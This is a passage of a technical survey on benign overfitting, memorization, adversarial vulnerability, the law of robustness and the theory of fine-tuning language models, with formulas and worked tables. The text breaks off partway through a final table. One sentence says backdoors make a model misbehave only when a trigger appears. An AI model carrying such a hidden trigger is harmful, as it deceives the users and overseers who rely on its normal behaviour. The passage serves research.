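In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyze training on images that an adversary has altered slightly to raise the loss. In their model, one patch of each image contains the signal and the others contain noise. When the alterations are small, attention learns to pick out the signal. When they are larger, up to about the length of the signal vector, attention stays nearly uniform, so the transformer acts as a linear model and needs a stronger signal. In both cases, it can fit the altered training set and still have a low test error. Because every label in this model is correct, the theorem shows only that a transformer can safely fit irrelevant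 background, which is a weaker result than safely fitting wrong labels.

A model can also fit noisy examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) tested a simplified model that compares each new input with a label-weighted average of the examples in the prompt. In one test, 20% of the labels were wrong, both in the prompt and on the new inputs. When the two classes were far apart, the model fit 99% of the prompt's labels and correctly predicted 80% of the new ones, the highest accuracy possible with that much noise. When the classes were close together, it still fit about 75% of the prompt's labels but did no better than chance on new inputs.

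### How small networks store wrong answers

Experiments with arithmetic show that a network can learn a rule and its exceptions together. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112. Once the networks were large enough to fit every label, making them wider generally improved their accuracy on new sums or left it unchanged.

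Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the networks still learned the rule, but the memorized errors masked it in their output. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest wave. The reduced network answered new sums almost perfectly, while the discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

This resembles the split between strong and weak directions in linear regression, except that here the noise spoiled the output until Liu and Lu filtered it out. Their filter also relied on a known mathematical solution for modular addition. A more general method, which sorted whole neurons into two groups, worked less well because most of the rule was spread across many neurons.

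With fewer wrong labels in the training data, the output itself can remain accurate. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. Partway through training, the model gave the correct answer even to the mislabeled sums. It later memorized the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly. Even then, Du and colleagues could read the correct first digit from a middle layer for about half of the mislabeled sums, although the final output was wrong.

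They also trained a model on questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" When they erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized, too. It was using its general computation to recall these answers, even though it could in principle have stored them without identifying the mentor.

Liu and Lu observed that, early in training, their networks fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. They suggest that wrong labels influence the weights more than correct ones do when every step uses the whole training set. Early stopping therefore may not always separate signal from noise.

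### Whether ordinary theory already explains this

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that benign overfitting doesn't require a new theory of generalization. He attributes it to soft inductive biases, which favor simple functions among those that fit the data, even when the model can represent almost any function.

His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is above 1. Because the penalty is larger for higher powers, the fitted polynomial is a straight line when the data points lie on one, but it can also use its higher powers to pass through points that are pure noise. In three test problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every data size.

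An older theorem makes the idea precise. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function h a prior probability P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound depends on the prior probability of the function that training found, not on how many functions the model could represent. That probability can be high if the function compresses to a small file. Wilson cites a related bound that guarantees a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

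A more traditional bound can also recover the benign overfitting theorem for Gaussian data. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider all exact fits whose weights have length at most B. Under suitable conditions, every such fit has a squared test error of at most about B²T/n, where T is the total variance of the weak directions. Fitting the noise takes weights of length about σ√(n/T). If the signal adds little to that length, the bound is about σ², the lowest possible error.

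A defender of the special theory can reply that Wilson uses a looser definition, calling overfitting benign when a model can fit noise but still generalizes well on structured data. Bartlett and colleagues ask how much error remains after a model has actually fit the noise, and the bound based on prior probability gives a poor estimate of that error.

Suppose labels are binary and a random 10% are wrong. A function that fits them all must encode which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. That makes ln(1/P(h)) at least about 0.325n, so the bound on test error is at least 40%. A sharper version for functions with zero training error still gives about 28%, even if the true test error is close to 10%. The bound shows that the model has learned something, but it cannot distinguish benign from tempered overfitting.

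The bound of Koehler and colleagues is tight enough to do so, but they prove it only for Gaussian inputs, and it applies only to exact fits. They note that several earlier attempts to apply standard uniform bounds to such models failed. The special theory also gives a lower limit on the harm, so we can use it to tell when fitting noise must be harmful.

The two approaches also differ on how much the training algorithm matters. Wilson holds that it matters little in large networks, because solutions that generalize well far outnumber those that don't. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as normally trained ones. In linear regression, by contrast, Barzilai and Shamir's results imply that whether overfitting is benign can depend on the kind of exact fit an algorithm tends to produce.

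Wilson's account does not explain why larger networks tend toward simpler solutions. The theory of benign overfitting is also incomplete. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* lists as an unsolved problem finding a general rule, beyond least-squares regression, for when overfitting is harmless. Later theorems on transformers solve only narrow cases of this problem.

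## How far one training example moves a model that fits everything

When a minimum-norm model gains one more training example, it fits the new label exactly, even if the label is wrong. How much its prediction for another input changes depends on what that input has in common with the new one, beyond what the existing examples already determine.

### The update formula

A linear model predicts θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features that represents the input x. The kernel is the dot product of two such lists:

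k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z)

One training example changes the model's prediction at another input by a large amount when the two inputs have similar features. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, write the minimum-norm prediction at x as a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and each training input. Training examples therefore affect a prediction only through the kernel.

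Suppose a model fits n examples exactly and someone adds another, (x₀, y₀). The new solution must still fit the old labels, so the change in the weights has to be perpendicular to the features of every old example. Like any minimum-norm solution, it must also be a weighted sum of the training features. Only one direction meets both conditions. It is u, the part of φ(x₀) that remains after subtracting everything the old features can reproduce. The model moves along u until it fits y₀, which gives the formula that Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, derive:

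new f(x) = old f(x) + (y₀ − old f(x₀)) × q(x, x₀)/q(x₀, x₀)

Here q(x, x₀) = φ(x)·u is the leftover similarity between x and x₀. In terms of the kernel,

q(x, x₀) = k(x, x₀) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x₀)

where K is the table of kernel values among the old examples, and k(x, X) lists those between x and each old example.

Suppose the model has one training input, a, with label 1, and we add x₀ with the wrong label, −1. Every input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, and k(a, x₀) is 0.6. The old prediction at x₀ is then 0.6, so the error to correct is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, and q(x₀, x₀) is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

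| Input | Similarity to a | Similarity to x₀ | Leftover similarity to x₀ | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₀ | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | −1 |
| P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.6 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are equally similar to x₀, but the prediction at P changes ten times as much because Q is so close to the old example a that a largely fixes the prediction there. The prediction at R moves in the opposite direction because R resembles a, and the model has to put more weight on a to lower the prediction at x₀ while keeping the one at a unchanged.

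Large leftover similarities are rare when there are many spare directions. In isotropic data with p weights and n examples, the ratio q(x, x₀)/q(x₀, x₀) at a new input is typically about 1/√(p − n) in size, which is 1 with one spare direction and 0.045 with 500. With many spare directions, one example therefore has little effect on distant inputs, although the effects of many examples that push the same way can add up.

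The formula is exact only when the features are fixed. Ordinary neural networks also change their features during training, so for them it is an approximation.

### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists connected small influence with good generalization long before they studied interpolation. Besides uniform stability, which covers the worst case, they use leave-one-out stability, the average rise in the loss on an example when it is removed from the training set. A removed example is equivalent to a new one because the model wasn't trained on either, so if the rise is small, training error is a good estimate of test error. Rangamani and colleagues use a standard result that the average rise is also an upper limit on excess test error.

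For interpolating models, this guarantee is trivial. The loss on an example is zero while the example is in the training set, so the average rise equals the test error, and the guarantee reduces to excess error being no larger than total error.

Rangamani and colleagues therefore add a separate bound based on the condition number of K, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. A high condition number means the equations are near-singular. For large isotropic datasets, the condition number is about 1,760 when p is 1.1n, 34 when p is 2n, and 3.7 when p is 10n. So the bound peaks at the interpolation threshold and falls beyond it, as test error does in double descent.

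Among all exact fits, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest bound. This doesn't prove that it has the smallest error, but in a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and 200 noise-free examples, Rangamani and colleagues found that test error rose as they moved away from it, while training error stayed at zero.

The update formula also limits how many mistakes the model can make. Liang and Recht show that when a new example arrives, the squared error on it equals q(x₀, x₀) times the resulting increase in the model's squared norm. If the labels are 1 and −1 and examples arrive one at a time, adding up these squared errors shows that the model misclassifies at most R²B² examples on arrival, where R² is the largest kernel value of any input with itself and B is the norm of the final fit. For example, if R² is 1 and the squared norm is 500 after 10,000 examples, the model made at most 500 mistakes.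 If the labels are random, the squared norm after n examples averages at least n/R², so the bound allows a mistake on every example.

Such results are harder to obtain for deep networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that two minimum-norm networks need not have similar parameters, even when their training sets differ by only one example.

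### How fitted noise creates adversarial vulnerability

The benign overfitting theorem bounds the average harm from wrong labels, but a model that fits a wrong label is still wrong at that input and usually at nearby inputs too. Backdoors rely on the same difference between average and local effects, since they make a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger.

An attacker can also exploit the way a model fits noise, by altering an input slightly until the model gets it wrong. In the earlier dataset with 100 examples, five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones with a total variance of 10, fitting the noise takes weights of length about σ√(100/10), or 3.2σ. With these weights, moving an input a distance of 1 in a random direction changes the prediction by only about 0.03σ, but moving it the same distance in the worst direction changes the prediction by 3.2σ. That distance is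 sizable, since a typical input has a length of about 3.9, but smaller moves are enough with a larger dataset. Benign overfitting requires a total weak variance much smaller than n, which also makes the noise-fitting weights long. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that the error under attack can grow without limit in this regime, even when the true function is robust.

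Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) give an argument in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that applies to every kind of classifier. Suppose small balls of radius ρ cover most of the data, and each ball contains inputs of only one class. If labels are wrong at random, a large enough training set will have at least one mislabeled example in every ball. A classifier that fits the training set is wrong at these examples, and every input in a ball is within 2ρ of one. An attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can therefore make the classifier fail on every input in the balls.

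With 100 equally likely balls and 1% of labels wrong, the theorem requires about 76,000 examples for this to happen with 95% probability. Test error without an attack can still be close to zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabeled points.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this on noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1. Across a range of label noise rates, a network that fit every label had near-zero test error, but its error under adversarial attack rose sharply. Most successful attacks produced inputs that the network represented much like mislabeled training examples of the other class.

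In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a similar result for predicting numbers. In one simulation, they fitted 80 noisy samples of the curve x³ − x, for x between −2 and 2, and let an attacker shift each test input by up to 0.05. The table gives the median squared error over 100 runs.

| Method | No attack | Attack of up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
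| Local polynomial, which smooths over noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same curve, moved to within 0.3 of each training label at that point only | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that fits every label exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second method shows the effect most clearly. It differs from the first only at the 80 training inputs. A new input almost never matches one of these exactly, but an attacker can choose an input that does.

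More data can make this worse, because an attack of the same size then reaches more noisy points. A model that fits its data exactly is no longer guaranteed to improve with more data once the attack distance is about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants, with a million examples that distance is 0.000001 in one dimension and 0.5 in 20 dimensions, so the problem is most severe when data are dense. Peng and Yang show that a model avoids the problem if it stays away from the noisy labels by a gap proportional to √(log n).

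*Mind the spikes* (2023) reaches a related conclusion for kernel regression in a fixed number of dimensions, where overfitting can be benign only if the fitted function has large derivatives. These let it jump to each noisy label and quickly return.

Fitting label noise is only one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than their theorem implies, and they also blame overly simple decision boundaries. In experiments for *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), label errors made by human annotators did less harm than the uniformly random errors that most theorems assume.

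### The law of robustness

A model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that if a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions to well below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

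√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level it fits. With 100 input dimensions, a model with one parameter per example has a constant of at least about 10. Bringing the limit down to 1 takes 100 parameters per example.

In their proof, Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. A single function with Lipschitz constant L then has a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²) of fitting n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so probably none of them fits the data unless p is at least about nd/L².

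About nd parameters are also enough to fit the training data exactly with a smooth function. A model can store every training input with its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump at each input.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on the 60,000 MNIST digits. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters, if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet it suggests 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, because the true dimension and noise level are unknown.

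The law of robustness requires parameters of reasonable size. For networks with one hidden layer and standard activations, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this condition, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the law to models with several outputs and to some kinds of dependent data.

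A large enough model can fit the data smoothly, but it doesn't always do so. Peter cites a result showing that regression on random features stays vulnerable at any size, while some wide networks become robust once the number of parameters, p, reaches about nd. A linear model always has as many parameters as input dimensions, so adding dimensions doesn't change the law's limit of √n.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a version for classifiers that uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a related measure of stability rose with network width, as did test accuracy. They suggest that the law may help explain large language models, which they describe as able to reach nearly zero training loss. That description fits fine-tuning on a small dataset better than pretraining.

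### When size helps and when it hurts

Sanyal and colleagues' theorem applies to a classifier of any size that fits the wrong labels, and a larger model is more likely to fit them. By the law of robustness, a model must be large to fit noise smoothly. Growing a model past the interpolation threshold therefore creates one vulnerability, but growing it further can reduce another by allowing a smoother fit.

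A smoother model spreads the effect of a wrong label further. Suppose a model fits a wrong label of −1 at an input where the right answer is 1. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its output must stay negative everywhere within a distance of 1/L of that input. A smoother model has a smaller L, so this region is larger. The same smoothness protects predictions at correctly labeled inputs from small changes to the input.

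As data become dense, conflicting labels get too close together for any smooth function to fit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that for some datasets of n examples in d dimensions, every exact fit has a Lipschitz constant of at least about n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. Extra parameters can therefore help keep the fit smooth only while d is large enough relative to the amount of data.

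Stopping training early avoids both problems, because both results apply only to models that fit the noise. In Sanyal and colleagues' two-digit experiment, the network had learned the correct labels by the 20th iteration. It was much less vulnerable then than at the 160th, when it had also fit the wrong labels.

### Why rare examples may need memorizing

A model that never fits unusual labels will also miss the ones that are correct. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines the memorization of a training example as the probability that the model gets it right when trained on the full dataset, minus that probability when the example is left out. Memorization can help because, under the update formula, fitting a correct label on an unusual input improves predictions wherever leftover similarity is high, just as fitting a wrong label worsens them.

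Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. Many subpopulations are rare, so a dataset of n examples contains only one example of some of them. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all inputs, fitting its one example noticeably improves accuracy. A single example may also be an outlier that will hardly ever recur, but the training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so the best strategy is to fit both.

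One calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the ith most common is 1/i as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples, so fitting none of them raises the error by about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error in this setting is about 15%.

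Label noise reduces the benefit, but fitting a lone example still helps if its label is more likely to be correct than any other label. If a subpopulation has many examples, the model can learn the correct label from the others, and fitting a mislabeled example can do harm. The result also assumes that a model can't predict well on a subpopulation it has never seen, which is less true when subpopulations share useful features.

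Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a dataset. They gave each training image a memorization score, which is how much more often networks trained with the image classified it correctly than networks trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

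Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorized training image strongly improved accuracy on one test image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy.

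Part of this effect comes from how the dataset was collected. The most strongly linked pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of pairs had weaker links, and these mostly showed similar but separate scenes.

Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features had already placed the memorized images near others of their class. Applying the update formula to a trained network's final features, which treats the kernel as fixed, can therefore greatly understate how much an example changed the network.

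Later work supports the theory but limits where it applies. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as further support. The survey also warns that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that the theory's assumptions may not hold for typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorizing rare examples also helps with new combinations of familiar features. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), by contrast, reports that a training method designed to limit memorization improved generalization when the mix of subpopulations changed.

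Defenses against adversarial attacks involve the same trade-off. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained a network on images altered by an attacker. The network failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fit most of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way also failed to fit correctly labeled images with high memorization scores, and they misclassified similar test images that an ordinary network got right. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy lost in robust training to these rare images. Accuracy on unaltered test images was 95% for an ordinary network and 82% for one trained against their strongest attack.

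## Why fine-tuning a pretrained model differs from training from scratch

Fine-tuning can fit a small dataset exactly in many ways. What the model learned in pretraining strongly affects which fit fine-tuning finds and how that fit changes the model's answers to other prompts.

### Parameters per token

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on newer datasets.

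A model cannot store that much text. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorizing them because they contain no pattern. Storage leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 3.6 gigabytes, but Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different setup, which makes an exact fit even less plausible.

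In experiments by Morris and colleagues, double descent appeared when the dataset's size in bits began to exceed the model's capacity. Ordinary pretraining uses far more data than the model has capacity for, so the model cannot interpolate its corpus.

Fine-tuning usually involves more parameters than training tokens, the reverse of pretraining. A set of 500 answers with 300 tokens each has 150,000 target tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters has about 47,000 parameters per token. Even at its lowest rank, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, or 20 per token. If each of those could store 3.6 bits, the update could hold 72 bits per token, more than the 17 bits needed to identify any token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The theory of interpolation therefore applies more directly to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

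### The linear approximation

Most of that theory concerns linear models, and a neural network is approximately linear in its parameters if they change only slightly. If θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights and θ the list after fine-tuning, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the output for input x changes as that parameter changes. These gradients serve as the features of a linear model, and their dot product is its kernel, called the neural tangent kernel:

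k(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(z; θ₀)

With squared error, gradient descent then finds the exact fit closest to the pretrained weights. Its predictions are

new f(x) = old f(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − old f(X))

where X and y are the fine-tuning inputs and labels, and K is the table of kernel values among those inputs.

This formula shows two differences from training from scratch. Fine-tuning fits only y − old f(X), the part of each label that the pretrained model doesn't already predict, so training on a dataset it already predicts perfectly changes nothing. The kernel is also computed from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Two prompts are similar under this kernel if the same small weight changes would move both outputs in the same direction, which depends on how the pretrained model processes them.

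In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the two assumptions behind this account, that the output changes linearly with the weights and that the gradients stay nearly fixed during training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a kernel predictor did about as well as real fine-tuning, and on 8 of those, the training process also consistently met both assumptions. The standard was lenient, since the linear version only had to reproduce half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

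The approximation failed on five tasks, including one that sorts questions by type. On that task, with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80% accuracy and the kernel predictor reached 56%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt was the cause, because it was only a colon and didn't indicate the task. In their theory, the approximation holds for very wide networks if the prompt makes the task similar to the pretraining task, because the weights then need to change only a little.

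One can also force the weights to stay close to their pretrained values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalize the squared distance from those values and prove a limit on the gap between the real model and its linear version. On a sentiment task, one penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34 and barely affected accuracy. But the gap between the outputs of the real and linear models fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, so keeping the weights close didn't make this model close to linear.

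Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that the approximation's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√width for certain attention networks. They use this to explain why two to five passes through a fine-tuning set are usually enough. Their theorem covers regression and assumes the kernel can represent the difference between the pretrained model and the target. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) assumes the approximation holds and uses it to make LoRA behave more like full fine-tuning.

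The linear view does not cover how a network learns new features. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a task that depends on several features, where the network learned all but one in pretraining. Fine-tuning can find the missing feature and keep the others, and the number of examples it needs grows with the input dimension but not with the number of features already learned. A randomly initialized network cannot recover the target from that many examples. The proof requires noise-free labels, perpendicular features and an output layer that learns much faster than the hidden layer.

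### Why small updates are enough

A fine-tuning task may need far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted the change in the weights to a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed random projection, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. They defined a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, it was about 200 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, using a dataset of 3,700 sentence pairs, and about 800 for a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining continued and was generally lower in larger models.

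Two hundred numbers are enough here because the correct labels follow a pattern the pretrained model can already almost express, so one small adjustment improves many answers at once. A linear model with 200 numbers could not fit 3,700 arbitrary labels, because each would need a separate adjustment.

The kernel helps explain why low-rank updates work. Malladi and colleagues point out that at the start of training, the gradient with respect to LoRA's trainable parameters is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough. LoRA should therefore affect other prompts much as full fine-tuning does, where the linear approximation holds.

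Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the update much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%, and this method worked best with at least a million trained parameters. They attribute the gap to supervised training having to learn a written solution's incidental wording along with its useful steps. In reinforcement learning, they argue, features that earn reward recur across many sampled answers and their effects add up, while irrelevant variation cancels out. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

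An update this small lets us bound how far the error rate on new problems can exceed the training error rate. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. If every setting of those bits has the same prior probability, we can apply the bound based on prior probability that Wilson uses to explain benign overfitting. With 7,500 training problems and 95% confidence, the error rate on new problems is at most about 10 percentage points above the training error rate. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of update to compute such guarantees. They cover only new problems from the same source as the training problems, so they don't limit how much 26 bytes can change answers on other subjects.

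### How pretraining selects among exact fits

The minimum-norm rule treats every feature alike, but pretraining can make some features easier to use than others. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for diagonal linear networks, where the effective weight on each input feature is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. If the model used a feature during pretraining, the feature's first-layer weight is large, so a small change to its second-layer weight changes the effective weight a lot.

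Fine-tuning finds the exact fit with the lowest total penalty, where a small weight z on a feature adds a penalty of about z²/(2√k), and k increases with the feature's pretrained weight. For example, if both layers start pretraining at equal scale, the scale parameter is 0.1, and the second layer is reset to zero before fine-tuning, the penalty for a small weight is about 5.5 times lower on a feature with a pretrained weight of 1 than on one with a pretrained weight of 0. For weights that are large compared with √k, the penalty grows more like the absolute value of z, which favors solutions that use few features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialization settings also affected fine-tuning in ResNets and small transformers.

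Two pretrained models can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning even if they predict their pretraining data equally well. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The models' accuracy on groups that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%.

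Most models did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 89%, whether or not they could handle mixed groups. The models that generalized best tended to change their weights least. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal representation of one of the best, the two models' accuracy on mixed groups rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy its outputs did not help. Pretraining loss and in-domain accuracy therefore do not reliably predict how fine-tuning will change a model's answers to other kinds of prompts.

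### Noise in fine-tuning data

Fitting noisy fine-tuning data exactly can be harmful. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) models pretraining as a minimum-norm fit to one task, and fine-tuning as the exact fit to a second task that is closest to the pretrained weights. In this model, the pretrained weights have high bias on the second task, and the fine-tuned weights have high variance because they fit the noise. Hao and colleagues call this overadaptation, and show that averaging the two sets of weights can reduce the error.

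Suppose, for example, that the pretrained model's prediction is off by a fixed amount b, and the fine-tuned model's prediction is right on average but has noise of variance v. If we mix the two models' weights, with a share t from the fine-tuned model, the expected squared error is (1 − t)²b² + t²v. When b² and v are equal, an even mixture has half the expected squared error of either model.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on general instructions and had GPT-4 score their answers to 80 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B scored 5.68 after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.84 with a penalty on the size of the weights, and 5.96 when they also averaged the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 6.57, 6.81 and 7.10. The gains are modest, but the same pattern appeared in all three models.

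LoRA limits how much noise a model can fit, but only on large datasets. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) shows that a rank-r change to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, so it cannot fit every possible labeling of more examples than that. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is 8,191 examples at rank 1 and 261,120 at rank 32. A fine-tuning set of a few hundred examples is far below either limit, even before counting the model's other matrices.

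Steele's analysis of training time is more relevant to small datasets. The gradients of correctly labeled examples point in similar directions and add up, while those of mislabeled examples are scattered. The model therefore learns the common pattern first and memorizes the exceptions later. The argument assumes the linear approximation and that the wrong labels are inconsistent with each other. If they all follow one pattern, their gradients add up too.

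*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a single attention layer that is pretrained on plentiful data and then fine-tuned by fitting a rank-one update to a smaller set. In this setting, errors left over from pretraining affect the update exactly as extra noise would. When fine-tuning reuses pretraining inputs that the model has memorized, test error can be a poor guide to how well the update recovers the true change in the weights.

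### When many examples push the same way

Fine-tuning can change a model broadly even when each example has little effect on its own. Suppose a score measures some tendency in the model's answers, such as a willingness to give unsafe advice. The pretrained model scores 0 on every prompt, and each of n fine-tuning examples has a label of +1 or −1. The kernel, which measures similarity between prompts, is 1 for a prompt with itself and 0.01 for any two different prompts. Training finds the minimum-norm change that fits all the labels.

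If every label is +1, all the examples have the same coefficient a in the solution. The prediction at each training prompt is a × (0.99 + 0.01n), which must equal 1. A new prompt has a similarity of 0.01 to each of the n examples, so its score changes by

0.01n / (0.99 + 0.01n)

If the labels have random signs, they mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about √n in size, so √n replaces n in the numerator, and the shift can be in either direction.

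| Examples | Shift if all labels are +1 | Average shift if 20% are −1 | Typical size of shift with random signs |
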